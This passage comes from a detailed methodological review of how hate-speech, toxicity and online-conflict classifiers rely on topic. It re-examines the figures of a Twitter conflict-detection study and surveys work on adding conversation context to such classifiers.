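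They also compared the datasets by the share of abusive posts in each of three broad topic groups. The percentages for Founta's abusive tweets do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Abusive posts | General topics (%) | Identity or offensive topics (%) | Wikipedia-specific topics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, toxic | 48 | 34 | 18 |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexist | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Founta, abusive | 58 | 33 | 8 |

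By this measure, the sexist tweets are closest in topic to the toxic Wikipedia comments. Yet the classifier that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained on Wikipedia transferred worst to the sexist tweets and best to Founta's abusive tweets. Broad topic cannot explain this result, but a difference in definitions or the larger amount of implicit abuse in the sexist tweets could. The three groups are too coarse to rule out an effect from narrower topics, such as a single television show.

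Later work has not settled how much each cause contributes. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites an evaluation across four English datasets in which macro F1 fell by 2 to 30 points, and it names the same two causes, topic bias and differing definitions.

Which posts a classifier gets wrong is more informative than the size of the drop in its score. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) sorts a hate speech classifier's errors by topic. The classifier, which uses numerical representations of text from a large language model, tended to label harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hate. It tended to miss hateful tweets about the American right and alt-right, and it made both kinds of error with tweets about Islam. Because the errors change direction with the subject,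 they suggest topic bias more than a definition of hate broader than the test set's, which would probably produce false alarms on all these subjects.

### Holding topics back

An unseen-topic test divides a single dataset by topic, which keeps the platform and the label definitions fixed. In *Topic Aware Probing*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024) do this systematically. They use a topic model to divide the dataset into topics, then split each topic into five parts. They train a small classifier on four parts of one topic and test it on the fifth part and on the corresponding part of every other topic. They repeat this for all parts and topics, and for ten topic models with between 5 and 50 topics. The difference between the average scores on seen and unseen topics indicates how much the task depends on topic.

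They applied it to tasks other than detecting abuse. One was to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped, which should have nothing to do with topic. Another was to tell idioms from literal uses, such as "blow our own trumpet" from an angel "blowing a yellow trumpet". The table gives the results for the layer of BERT that did best on each task, and for GloVe, an older method that represents words according to which other words tend to appear near them. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

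| Task and representation | Seen topics | Unseen topics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words, BERT | 0.945 | 0.936 | 0.009 |
| Idioms, BERT | 0.861 | 0.771 | 0.090 |
| Idioms, GloVe | 0.775 | 0.657 | 0.118 |

The near-zero difference for swapped words shows that the method doesn't find topic effects everywhere. On idioms, BERT lost about nine points on unseen topics but stayed well above chance, so it had also learned something that carries over to new topics.

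Each abuse classifier trains on one topic at a time, so it has little chance to learn that football posts are more abusive than cooking posts. The test would mostly measure whether signs of abuse learned on one topic work on another. People may use different insults about footballers and chefs, in which case the score would fall on unseen topics even if the classifier had learned no spurious correlation between topic and abuse. To test whether a classifier treats football itself as a sign of abuse, researchers would have to train on several topics together and hold one out, as Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues did for arguments.

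Topic models group posts by their words. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, instead trained a hate speech classifier and grouped posts that had similar internal numerical representations in it. They put the groups farthest from the rest into the test set, keeping the share of each label equal in training and testing, and trained new classifiers on the remaining posts.

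With a random split of a Reddit dataset, four transformers scored an F1 of about 82 for hate. With the new split, most scores were between 0 and 25. Züfle and colleagues used a second dataset, HateXplain, to check whether the new split had made the training data too poor to learn from. On a separate random sample of HateXplain posts, classifiers trained on the new split did about as well as those trained on ordinary data, so they had learned the task but failed on a particular part of it.

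The whole drop in score cannot be attributed to topic. On HateXplain, scores fell more when the training and test posts shared fewer words (a correlation of −0.51). On Reddit, the drop was significantly related only to the number of hate keyword categories that were scarce in the training data (0.47). No single visible property explained the failures on both datasets. In the two HateXplain splits that the researchers plotted, the test posts lay between the regions for harmless and hateful posts, so they may have been hard to classify. Züfle and colleagues regard the scores as a worst case that probably understates performance in real use.

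### Searching for shortcuts and testing them

All these tests either need someone to suspect a topic in advance or leave the cause of a failure unclear. *UNMASK*, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, searches for shortcuts automatically and then tests whether a given classifier uses them. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
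2. Software repairs or discards faulty patterns and merges duplicates. It keeps patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. The software looks at examples that contain a pattern but have a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier wrongly gives them the expected label unusually often.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the suspect label then falls clearly, the pattern counts as a shortcut that it uses.

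The last step deals with the problem of damaged text, because the edited examples are still complete sentences with valid labels. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

For natural language inference, the search produced 625 proposals, which were reduced to 172 distinct patterns, and ten of these were selected for testing. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa used six, although both had trained on the same data. A correlation in a dataset therefore doesn't determine what a classifier will learn from it. The pattern most strongly linked to a label, which pairs words like "always" in one sentence with words like "never" in the other, failed the test on both classifiers. However, removing it still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, and it occurs in only 1 percent of contradictory pairs, so there may have been too few examples to establish an effect.

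On Civil Comments, there were 1,695 proposals and again ten finalists. Both classifiers used all ten. The table shows how many percentage points the predicted probability of "toxic" fell when the editor removed six of the patterns.

| Pattern | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms ("idiot", "stupid") | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Sexual orientation terms | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | 48.5 | 47.8 |
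| Religious keywords | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| Frequent "you" | 39.7 | 40.1 |
| Interjections | 24.3 | 28.4 |

These figures are upper limits for each pattern, because the editor removed several at once if they occurred in the same comment. When it removed interjections alone, the effect on BERT was no longer significant.

Even a causal test can show that a classifier uses a word without settling whether it should. The largest effect is for insults, which are ordinary evidence of toxicity and not a shortcut in any useful sense. Ravuru and Srivastava reason differently about film reviews. The search again found words such as "excellent" and "stupid", but none of the 13 patterns it could test on two datasets affected BERT's predictions. They say this is as it should be, since such words express the sentiment that the label measures. By the same reasoning, insults express toxicity, yet *UNMASK* counts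 them as exploited. Redundancy may be a simpler explanation for the difference. A review that praises a film usually does so in several ways, so BERT can do without one of them, while a comment's toxicity may depend on a single insult.

The search found patterns that a word ranking would miss. The ten words with the highest PMI on the same comments are all insults, whereas six of the ten *UNMASK* patterns include names of identity groups. But Ravuru and Srivastava list topic bias among the shortcuts their method cannot detect, because it can only express patterns as fixed rules. A short list of football words would fit in such a rule, but a subject that a classifier recognises from many loosely related words would not. Someone would have to identify that subject by other means before the editing step could test it.

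## The conflict-detection experiment with conversation features

Researchers can also remove topic words to test whether some classifiers depend on topic less than others. Canute and colleagues did this with Twitter conversations about controversial events. When they gave BERT facts about each conversation, such as how many people took part, removing topic words lowered its score less than it did without them. In the abstract of the published paper, they conclude that such information makes classifiers "robust to variations in topic".

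The drop is smaller, but whether that amounts to robustness depends on how it shrank and on what the scores measure. The paper is unclear about what they measure.

### Agonistic and antagonistic conflict

Canute and colleagues ultimately want to distinguish agonistic conflict, in which people treat their opponents as adversaries with a right to take part, from antagonistic conflict, in which they treat them as enemies to silence or shut out. The distinction comes from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democracy needs agonistic conflict. Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism* explains that adversaries fight each other's ideas "with vigour" but never question the right to defend them.

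Whether a conflict is agonistic or antagonistic does not depend on politeness. A furious argument about a pipeline can be agonistic, and a calm post is antagonistic if it proposes that the other side lose the right to speak. Pournaki and Olbrich point out that their category of criticism, which excludes personal disparagement, therefore covers only part of what Mouffe would call agonistic.

Canute and colleagues made a first attempt to find agonism automatically. They used three estimates between 0 and 1 for each conversation: the likelihood of conflict (*C*), of toxicity (*T*) and of constructiveness (*S*), meaning that a comment contributes to a civil discussion. Their scores measure how close a conversation comes to an ideal case:

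agonism score = 1 − √[ *T*² + (1 − *S*)² + (1 − *C*)² ]

unproductive score = 1 − √[ (1 − *T*)² + *S*² + (1 − *C*)² ]

A conversation with *C* = 0.9, *T* = 0.1 and *S* = 0.8 gets an agonism score of 0.76 and an unproductive score of −0.21. For each score, the team took the 100 highest-scoring conversations with back-and-forth replies and asked new annotators to sort them. Of the conversations that the annotators agreed were agonistic, 76.5 percent came from the agonism list. Of those they agreed were antagonistic, 80 percent came from the unproductive list. The scores evidently separate the two kinds of conversation to some extent, but the annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44) and put about a third of the conversations in neither category.

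The classifiers in the main experiment only detect whether there is conflict, so they would give a productive argument and a hateful one the same label.

### Collecting and labelling the conversations

The team searched for English replies using terms such as "vaccine", "tmx pipeline" and "will smith slap". For each match, they collected part of the surrounding conversation, either by following the chain of replies back towards the first message or by gathering neighbouring replies. They kept conversations of three to seven messages, which gave them 220,626 conversations from January 2020 to December 2022. In a random sample of 1,000, roughly 30 percent seemed to be between people who had not interacted before.

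Four students labelled 4,022 of these conversations using a set of 22 labels, with two students reading each conversation. They first decided whether the last message contained conflict, given the messages before it. If it did, they answered further questions, such as whom or what the conflict was aimed at, whether that target was taking part in the conversation, and whether the writer used sarcasm.

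Agreement on the first question was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.65. On the other labels, kappa ranged from 0.90 for whether the target was an individual to 0.02 for whether a reader needed cultural background, with sarcasm at 0.36. The experiment uses only the conflict label.

Canute and colleagues then dropped the 445 conversations (11 percent) on which the two students disagreed about conflict, which left 3,577. They acknowledge that this arguably makes the task easier. The dropped conversations presumably include many of the borderline cases, which would be hardest to classify. They used 80 percent of the remaining conversations for training and the other 716 for testing.

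### Fifty words from 22 topics

Because words such as "smith" had such large weights in their logistic regression, the team made a second version of the data without topic words. For each topic, they took the ten words with the highest class-based TF-IDF scores, which measure how typical a word is of a topic, and removed those that "seemed highly topic-specific".

The published list covers 22 topics or combinations of topics and contains 50 different words. For the trial between the actors Johnny Depp and Amber Heard, it has "depp", "heard", "amber" and "johnny". For the metaverse, the virtual world promoted by Facebook's parent company, it has "metaverse", "crypto" and "bsc".

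Most of these words fit the definition of a topic word, but some have other uses. "Heard" is also an ordinary verb. "Us", listed under Queen Elizabeth, may stand for the United States, but in lower case it is also the pronoun people use to set "us" against "them". "Groomers" is an accusation as well as the name of a topic. Because "defund" and "police" are both on the list, removing the topic words reduces the slogan "defund the police" to "the".

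Surprisingly, the list has no entry for Will Smith's slap, not even "smith", the word Canute and colleagues use to explain why removal was necessary. Unless the published list is incomplete, a classifier could still use names to recognise the 320 labelled conversations about the slap and 69 about a network outage at Rogers, a Canadian telephone company.

The gap matters more here than in most datasets because the last message in each conversation is the one that matched the search, so it normally contains a word that reveals the topic. Removing "metaverse" removes the clearest clue from every conversation found with that term, while conversations found with "will smith slap" still contain theirs.

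### How a participant count enters BERT

Canute and colleagues tested three kinds of extra information: toxicity and constructiveness scores from two existing classifiers, the number of participants (cardinality), and who replies to whom (topology).

To illustrate topology, they describe an argument about a mural. Amal announces the mural, Boróka and Carlu each object, Deniz mocks Amal in a reply to Boróka, Boróka answers Deniz, and Eryl corrects both Deniz and Carlu. The dataset records the whole network of replies, but the classifier loses most of that structure because it receives only a yes or no for whether any two people replied to each other. Here the answer is yes because Boróka and Deniz did, but it would also be yes for a quarrel between just two people.

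BERT normally takes in only text, which it turns into one list of numbers, or vector, per word. The team added the extra information through an attention gate, a component that shifts each word's vector by an amount learned in training. They adapted it from Jin and Aletras (2021), in *Modeling the Severity of Complaints in Social Media*. The version in *Integrating Multimodal Information in Large Pretrained Transformers* (2019) adds a speaker's tone of voice and facial expressions to the words of a video. With a single extra input *F* and a word vector *Z*, the formulas reduce to:

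*g* = *R*(*W*₁[*Z*; *F*] + *b*₁)

*H* = *g* · (*W*₂*F*) + *b*₂

*Z*′ = *Z* + *αH*, where *α* = min( *β*‖*Z*‖ / ‖*H*‖, 1 )

The gate *g* is calculated from the word and the extra input together, and it sets how much that input counts for that word. *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are learned in training, and *R* is a simple non-linear function. *H* is the proposed shift, and *Z*′ is the vector passed to the rest of the network. The factor *α* keeps the shift from outweighing the word's own vector. If *Z* has length 10, *H* has length 20 and *β* is 0.5, then *α* is 0.25 and the actual shift has length 5.

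In a video, each word comes with its own tone and expression. A conversation has only one participant count, so the gate presumably combines that count with every word. BERT can then learn, for instance, that "you" means something different in a thread with two people than in one with six.

Earlier gains from this kind of gate were small. Jin and Aletras sorted 1,235 Twitter complaints into four severity levels, and adding emotional information raised macro F1 from 54.7 to 55.7. The gain was statistically significant, but the scores had standard deviations of about 3 to 4 points across the ten test rounds.

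### The scores with and without topic words

The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs. Canute and colleagues report the two scores in each row, and the drops follow by subtraction. (Their text gives the drop for BERT with the last message as 0.32, but the scores make it 9.32.)

| Classifier and input | All words | Topic words removed | Drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
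| Logistic regression, last message | 38.30 | 33.82 | 4.48 | 11.7 |
| Logistic regression, all messages | 26.87 | 23.73 | 3.14 | 11.7 |
| Logistic regression, all messages, constructiveness and toxicity | 38.30 | 24.81 | 13.49 | 35.2 |
| BERT, last message | 94.58 | 85.26 | 9.32 | 9.9 |
| BERT, all messages | 96.06 | 85.42 | 10.64 | 11.1 |
| BERT, all messages, constructiveness and toxicity | 95.43 | 87.26 | 8.17 | 8.6 |
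| BERT, all messages, cardinality | 92.83 | 89.36 | 3.47 | 3.7 |
| BERT, all messages, topology | 94.40 | 88.92 | 5.48 | 5.8 |
| GPT-3, all messages | 91.95 | 85.85 | 6.10 | 6.6 |

"Context" in this table means both the earlier messages and the conversation features, which are the participant count and the reply structure. Adding the earlier messages did not make BERT less dependent on topic words. It raised the full-text score by 1.48 points but hardly changed the score without topic words, so the drop grew. A gain of about that size or less is not unusual. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026), adding the message being answered raised the best average F1 from 81.6 to 82. The claim of robustness is based on the conversation features.

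Adding earlier messages made logistic regression worse, probably because a bag of words does not record who wrote what. The label concerns the last message, but an insult in the first message counts as much as one in the last.

Canute and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on the full conversations. They call it a good test of topic-independence because its original training data ended around 2019, before most of the events in the dataset. That argument is weak, since BERT is older still and fine-tuning taught both models which topics go with conflict. GPT-3 did worse than every version of BERT on the full text, but not without topic words, as the paper claims. There, its score of 85.85 is slightly above BERT's scores for the last message and for all messages.

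### Why the drop became smaller

A drop can shrink because the classifier does better without topic words or because it does worse with them. Compared with BERT on all messages and no extra information, both happened:

| Information added | Reduction in the drop | Due to a lower score on the full text | Due to a higher score without topic words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructiveness and toxicity | 2.47 | 0.63 | 1.84 |
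| Cardinality | 7.17 | 3.23 | 3.94 |
| Topology | 5.16 | 1.66 | 3.50 |

Nearly half of the apparent benefit of cardinality comes from a lower starting score, but the rest is the best evidence for the claim. With the topic words removed, BERT with a participant count scores 89.36, the highest of any classifier tested, while BERT with the text alone scores 85.42.

It makes sense that a participant count would help more once topic words are removed. Deleting words doesn't change how many people took part, so if the count is related to conflict at all, it becomes more useful as the text becomes less informative. That is different from learning to recognise conflict by how people express it. BERT may rely on "metaverse" as much as before and use the count when that word is missing.

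The drop in the score on the full text is harder to explain, since BERT could have learned to ignore the participant count. The gate itself may have caused the drop. *Integrating Multimodal Information in Large Pretrained Transformers* reports tests with the gate at different depths of XLNet, a network similar to BERT. The score was 80.1 with the gate directly after the embedding layer, where the network first turns words into vectors, 85.6 with the gate one layer later, and about 85 without a gate. Canute and colleagues put their gate directly after the embedding layer. They could have checked its effect by feeding it a random number in place of the participant count. If a random number also lowered the full-text score and raised the other score, the number of participants would not explain either change.

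Logistic regression showed the opposite pattern. Adding constructiveness and toxicity scores raised its full-text score by 11.43 points but its score without topic words by only 1.08, so the drop grew from 3.14 to 13.49. This row is somewhat doubtful because its full-text score of 38.30 is identical to that of the last-message version, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. If the figures are right, the added features made logistic regression much more sensitive to the missing words, while making another kind of classifier slightly less sensitive.

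Three runs are also few for differences this small, and Canute and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied between runs. Only 114 of the 716 test conversations have no conflict. If the F1 scores are for that class, the 0.44-point difference between cardinality and topology after removal equals about one conversation per run.

It is also unclear whether the team retrained the classifiers on the shortened text. In one passage, the team says it used the version without topic words for the fine-tuning experiments, which suggests that it did. In another, it describes both versions as test data, which suggests that it trained the classifiers once and altered only the test conversations. In that case, damaged text would account for part of each drop. Readers could check the team's released code to find out.

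Canute and colleagues describe an ordinary 80–20 split with the same events on both sides, so the experiment does not test new topics. It also lacks the random-word control. The experiment measures robustness to the loss of particular words, and extending the result to "variations in topic" is an assumption.

### Which F1 score is it?

Canute and colleagues do not say which class their F1 scores are for, or whether they averaged over the two classes. Readers can work this out for one classifier, logistic regression with constructiveness and toxicity scores, because the paper gives its confusion matrix.

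| | Classifier: no conflict | Classifier: conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: no conflict | 27 | 87 |
| Humans: conflict | 0 | 602 |

The following calculations are not in the paper and use only these four counts. For the no-conflict class, precision is 27/27 and recall is 27/114, so F1 is 54/141, or 38.30%, which matches the published score.

| | Accuracy | F1, conflict | F1, no conflict | Macro F1 |
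|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 87.8 | 93.26 | 38.30 | 65.78 |
| Always "conflict" | 84.1 | 91.35 | 0 | 45.68 |

The logistic regression scores are therefore almost certainly for the no-conflict class, the harder of the two. The BERT and GPT-3 scores could be for either class, or they could be macro averages. The interpretation of the whole experiment depends on which they are, because the share of the lead over the majority baseline changes with it.

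| If the BERT scores are | Always "conflict" would score | Lead kept without topic words, all messages | Lead kept, with cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for no conflict | 0 | 89% | 96% |
| Macro F1 | 45.68 | 79% | 93% |
| F1 for conflict | 91.35 | None | None |

On the first two readings, BERT works well without topic words, and cardinality helps it keep more of its lead. On the third, every BERT score after removal is below what a rule that ignores the text would get, with the best, 89.36, two points short. BERT with cardinality would then be robust only in the sense that its score dropped less.

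The third reading would also invalidate the comparison between the two kinds of classifier. Logistic regression appears much worse in the table of scores, at 38.30 against BERT's 90 or more. But its F1 for conflict is 93.26, higher than the full-text scores of BERT with cardinality (92.83) and GPT-3 (91.95).

Neither reading is easy to rule out. If 96.06 is an F1 for the no-conflict class, BERT made only about nine mistakes on 716 conversations, compared with 87 for logistic regression. That would be surprisingly few for a judgement on which two trained readers disagreed 11 percent of the time, although the test set leaves out the cases they disagreed on. If 96.06 is for the conflict class, BERT made just under 50 mistakes, which seems more ordinary. But then it is odd that its scores fell so far below the score for always answering "conflict". A retrained classifier that found nothing useful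 in the text would give that answer nearly every time and score about 91. Scores of 85 would make more sense if the classifier was not retrained and was tested on damaged sentences.

### How far the topic alone would go

Canute and colleagues also give the share of conversations with conflict for each of their 14 largest topics. The shares range from 8 percent for the metaverse to 100 percent for President Biden's plan to forgive student loans, and the differences between topics are statistically significant (*p* < 0.005).

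These figures allow an estimate of how well a classifier could do if it knew only the topic. The paper does not include this calculation, which works like the topic floor described earlier. The classifier would answer "no conflict" for the metaverse and the Rogers outage and "conflict" for every other topic. The numbers of correct answers are estimates from rounded percentages.

| Topic | Conversations | Conflict (%) | Correct, always "conflict" | Correct, topic-only rule |
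|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse | 131 | 8 | 10 | 121 |
| Rogers outage | 69 | 48 | 33 | 36 |
| Social distancing | 615 | 62 | 381 | 381 |
| Vaccine | 76 | 89 | 68 | 68 |
| Elon Musk and Twitter | 268 | 90 | 241 | 241 |
| Nine others | 1,559 | 94 to 100 | 1,516 | 1,516 |
| All 14 | 2,718 | 82.8 | 2,250 (82.8%) | 2,362 (86.9%) |

Knowing the topic raises accuracy by about four points, and almost all of the gain comes from the metaverse topic. The effect on F1 again depends on the class. The topic-only rule scores 92.5 for conflict, compared with 90.6 for the constant answer, and 46.8 for no conflict, compared with zero.

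The logistic regression found 24 percent of the test conversations without conflict. Conversations about the metaverse make up about 26 percent of the conversations without conflict in these 14 topics, so a rule that looked only for the word "metaverse" would have found a similar share. The classifier may have learned little more than this rule, though Canute and colleagues do not report which 27 conversations it got right.

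Topic adds only about two points of F1 for the conflict class. If BERT's scores are for that class, most of its 10.64-point drop would have to come from something else, such as damaged text. If the scores are for the no-conflict class, topic could easily account for the whole drop.

The number of participants in a thread may also depend on its topic. Canute and colleagues observe that topics with a short, high peak of attention tend to have more conflict than those that people discuss for a long time. If a celebrity scandal also draws more people into each thread than a discussion of the metaverse does, a classifier that uses the participant count could keep its score after word removal while still depending on topic.

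The dataset is large enough to check this within a single topic. Social distancing has 615 labelled conversations, and about 234 of them have no conflict, which is half of all the conflict-free conversations in the 14 topics. If adding the participant count improved BERT's score within social distancing alone, the improvement would have to come from something other than identifying the topic.

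## Other evidence on conversation context

In Canute and colleagues' experiment, adding the participant count and reply structure made BERT's score less sensitive to missing topic words, but adding earlier messages did not. Other researchers have added similar information to classifiers for Reddit, Wikipedia, newspaper sites and X. Most wanted better scores and did not measure dependence on topic, so their results are only partly relevant to the claim.

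Different kinds of context are likely to have different effects. A participant count contains no topic words, but earlier messages contain many. Suppose each message in a thread about a pipeline has a 30 percent chance of containing the word "pipeline", independently of the others. If a classifier is given only the last message, its input includes the word in 30 percent of these threads. If it is given five messages, that rises to 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). If most pipeline threads in the training data are hostile, the longer input makes it easier to predict the label from the subject alone. The earlier messages may also clarify what the last one means, so adding them could make a classifier both more accurate and more dependent on topic.

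### Reply patterns across Reddit communities

*Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (Hessel and Lee, 2019) provides the best evidence that structure carries over to new subjects. Hessel and Lee tried to predict which Reddit posts would split a community's votes, using over 15,000 discussions from six communities, including Fitness, AskMen and AskWomen. In each community, they compared the quarter of posts with the highest share of upvotes to the quarter with the lowest, so random guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

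The structural features describe the first comments on a post. Some measure speed, such as the time before the first reply. Others measure the shape of the discussion, such as how deep reply chains go and what share of comments answer the post directly.

Words that predicted controversy in one community were a poor guide to it in another. The phrase "my parents" is associated with controversy in a personal finance community, where people write about living with their parents, but with a lack of controversy in a relationships community. Hessel and Lee therefore trained classifiers on one community and tested them on another. When classifiers used the text, speed and shape of the first hour's comments, accuracy on AskMen was 65.6 percent after training on AskMen and 55.8 percent after training on AskWomen, a loss of 63 percent of the advantage over guessing. Without the text, accuracy fell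 very little between these two communities, and structure generally transferred with less loss than text.

A classifier whose score drops less in other communities does not necessarily score higher there. A structural classifier that scored 56 percent both in its own community and elsewhere would barely beat the 55.8 percent above. Adding comment text helped most within a community, and classifiers that used it were more accurate overall.

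Like Canute and colleagues' participant count, these features may vary with topic. The median AskMen post had ten comments after 45 minutes, while the median LifeProTips post had fewer than ten after three hours. Hessel and Lee trained on one community at a time so that such differences would not reveal the subject. Split votes are also different from abuse or conflict, since people can disagree about a workout without being rude.

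### Two conversations from the same page

Another way to rule out the influence of topic is to compare conversations about the same subject. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) did this with Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They wanted to predict from the first comment and first reply, both civil, whether one of the two writers would later attack someone in the conversation.

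Subjects such as politics and religion attract more attacks, so the team paired each conversation that ended in an attack with a calm one from the same talk page, choosing the closest in time if there were several. Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, had selected the candidates, and crowdworkers had checked them. This produced 635 pairs (1,270 conversations) from 582 pages. The task was to predict which conversation in each pair would end in an attack, so knowing their shared topic, such as the Dyatlov Pass incident, would not help. The training data also excluded each test page, so the model could not have learned anything specific to that page.

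| Information taken from the first two comments | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Writers' experience and anonymity | 51.2 |
| Positive and negative words | 55.4 |
| Bag of words | 56.7 |
| Type of opening remark | 59.2 |
| Politeness | 60.5 |
| Politeness and type of remark | 61.6 |
| Perspective's toxicity scores | 60.5 |
| Toxicity, politeness and type of remark | 64.9 |
| Human judges, on a sample of 100 pairs | 72.0 |

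The politeness features include thanks, greetings and hedges ("I don't think"), which were more common in conversations that stayed calm. Direct questions were more common before an attack, as were sentences beginning with "you", which fits Ruster's finding about "you" in other Wikipedia discussions.

The lead of 4.9 points over a bag of words amounts to only about 31 pairs. It was wider in the 282 pairs where the attack came after the fourth comment: politeness and type of remark scored 67.4 percent, while the bag of words did no better than chance. Manner of address evidently carries information about where a conversation is heading that its subject does not. However, the scores are modest, and Perspective may have missed subtler attacks when it selected the candidates.

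Zhang and colleagues did not test reply structure, so their results do not directly support the claim about participant counts. The writers' experience and anonymity were almost useless here even though they contain no topic words, so a feature can avoid one kind of error without being informative. Politeness, by contrast, comes entirely from the text of earlier messages. Such messages can therefore supply topic-independent evidence, at least when researchers extract how people address each other and leave out what they are discussing.

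### Giving a classifier the earlier messages

Most researchers provide conversation context by adding the earlier text. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) separately examines whether seeing the preceding text on Twitter changes the labels people give, and whether training on those labels changes how well a classifier performs.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two groups of crowdworkers label the same 250 Wikipedia comments. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. The majority label differed between the groups for 13 comments (5.2 percent). Nine were labelled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

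That effect looks small because few of the comments were toxic. The group with context labelled 16 comments toxic, and the nine that became toxic are more than half of those. These numbers are tiny, but they show how context can matter a good deal for the comments a classifier is meant to find, even if it matters little for comments in general.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues then trained several classifiers, with and without the previous comment, on a larger collection of 20,000 comments. They found no evidence that context improved performance. They suspect that too few comments had labels that depended on context. Of the 10,000 comments that crowdworkers labelled in context, only 151 were toxic, so the classifiers had few examples from which to learn how a previous comment changes the meaning of a reply. The team measured overall performance and did not hold out any topics.

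Later results with longer contexts are more favourable. In *Harnessing Synergy in Context and Emoji for Joint Detection*, Hu, Byrne and colleagues (2026) built conversations from forum posts to detect harms such as cyberbullying and grooming. They too reported overall performance, which rose gradually as they added context, up to 16 sentences, and then levelled off.

### A question about a green study

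The clearest examples of context changing a comment's classification come from *HICC*, a dataset of German comments on X (Schmid, von Däniken and colleagues, 2025). One comment reads, in translation, "A green study?" It looks neutral on its own. But the thread is about research showing that wider roads attract more traffic, and an earlier reply has called Green party supporters brainless, so the question comes across as a sneer. Three language models classified the comment as harmless when given it alone and as toxic when given the thread as well.

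Thirteen students collected the comments by browsing news and social media, without searching for hateful words. Schmid and colleagues then asked each model about every hateful or toxic comment, first alone and then with the original post and all earlier direct replies to it. The table gives each model's recall. The last column covers the 102 comments that existing moderation tools had scored lowest.

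| Model | Comment alone (%) | With the thread (%) | Gain (points) | Gain on the hardest comments (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2 | 92.6 | 3.4 | 15.2 |
| Grok-3-mini | 87.9 | 91.2 | 3.3 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 89.2 | 90.4 | 1.2 | 16.2 |

The gains in recall are large on comments that contain little open hostility, as one would expect. But recall alone cannot show whether the models understood these comments better, since a model that flagged everything would have a recall of 100 percent. The students looked for comments under posts about refugees, Muslims, queer people and other frequent targets of abuse, where threads tend to be heated. A model could therefore have gained recall by becoming more willing to flag any reply in such a thread.

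Testing a model on harmless replies from the same threads would help distinguish the two explanations. If it also flagged a sincere "Which study?" under the post about roads, it would be reacting to the thread rather than the comment. The dataset doesn't allow this test because the students marked only 30 comments as needing no intervention and left most replies unlabelled.

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) contains both toxic and harmless comments, all labelled in context. They come from Reddit threads in six languages about particular events or products, such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine, car recalls and video games. GPT-4o labelled about 125,000 comments for training, and three fluent speakers per language labelled just under 3,000 for testing. Although the human annotators could see the thread, they agreed only moderately on whether a comment might be toxic (average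 kappa 0.42).

On that question, GPT-4o reached an average F1 of 77, weighted by class size, and a smaller classifier trained on its labels reached 67. Guessing at random in proportion to class size would give 50. Both systems always saw the thread, so the scores do not measure how much it helped. The training data also includes threads about every event in the test data. Since Schouten and colleagues link every thread to an event, other researchers could train a classifier without one event, test it on that event, and compare the results with and without earlier comments. That would show whether a thread helps on an unfamiliar subject or mainly helps a classifier recognise a familiar one.

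### When the context is the topic

Some researchers deliberately give a classifier the topic. Human moderators know what article a comment responds to, so it is reasonable for software to use that information too. The topic can settle what an ambiguous word means, as with the invented "clown" posts earlier, and some rules cannot be applied without it. For example, the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* removes irrelevant comments as well as offensive ones, and judging relevance requires knowing the subject of the article.

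*Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues, 2025) used 124,640 comments from this newspaper, half of which its moderators had deleted. A neural network that read only the comment classified 66.1 percent correctly. Adding the article's title raised this to 69.9 percent, and also adding the newspaper section raised it to 70.3 percent. GPT-3.5, which received instructions instead of training for this task, did not benefit. Its accuracy was 63.2 percent with the comment alone and 62.6 percent with the title.

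The trained network's gain is real, but it may come from learning which articles attract deleted comments rather than from interpreting each comment better. Krejca and colleagues report only overall scores, so we cannot tell from their results which explanation is right.

They also tried adding the share of a user's earlier comments that moderators had left online. A more elaborate network that used this share and the title reached 72.9 percent. A user's record contains no topic words, but it introduces another shortcut, because the classifier may now label a comment based on who wrote it, as it could with Waseem and Hovy's tweets.

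### A topic model for Croatian comments

Zosa, Shekhar and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Comments are Equal*, make a stronger case for using topic. They trained on about 80,000 comments from 2018 in the Croatian newspaper *24sata* and tested on 475,413 from 2019. A topic model sorted the vocabulary into 100 topics and estimated how much of each comment belonged to each one. The classifier received these proportions along with the text.

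| Information given to the classifier | Macro F1 | Lead over always answering "not blocked" |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 62.97 | 15.0 |
| Topic proportions | 62.20 | 14.2 |
| Text and topic proportions | 67.37 | 19.4 |

The last column is calculated from the published counts, in which 7.8 percent of the test comments are blocked. Using topic proportions alone gives about 95 percent of the lead that using the text gives, which at first looks like extreme dependence on topic.

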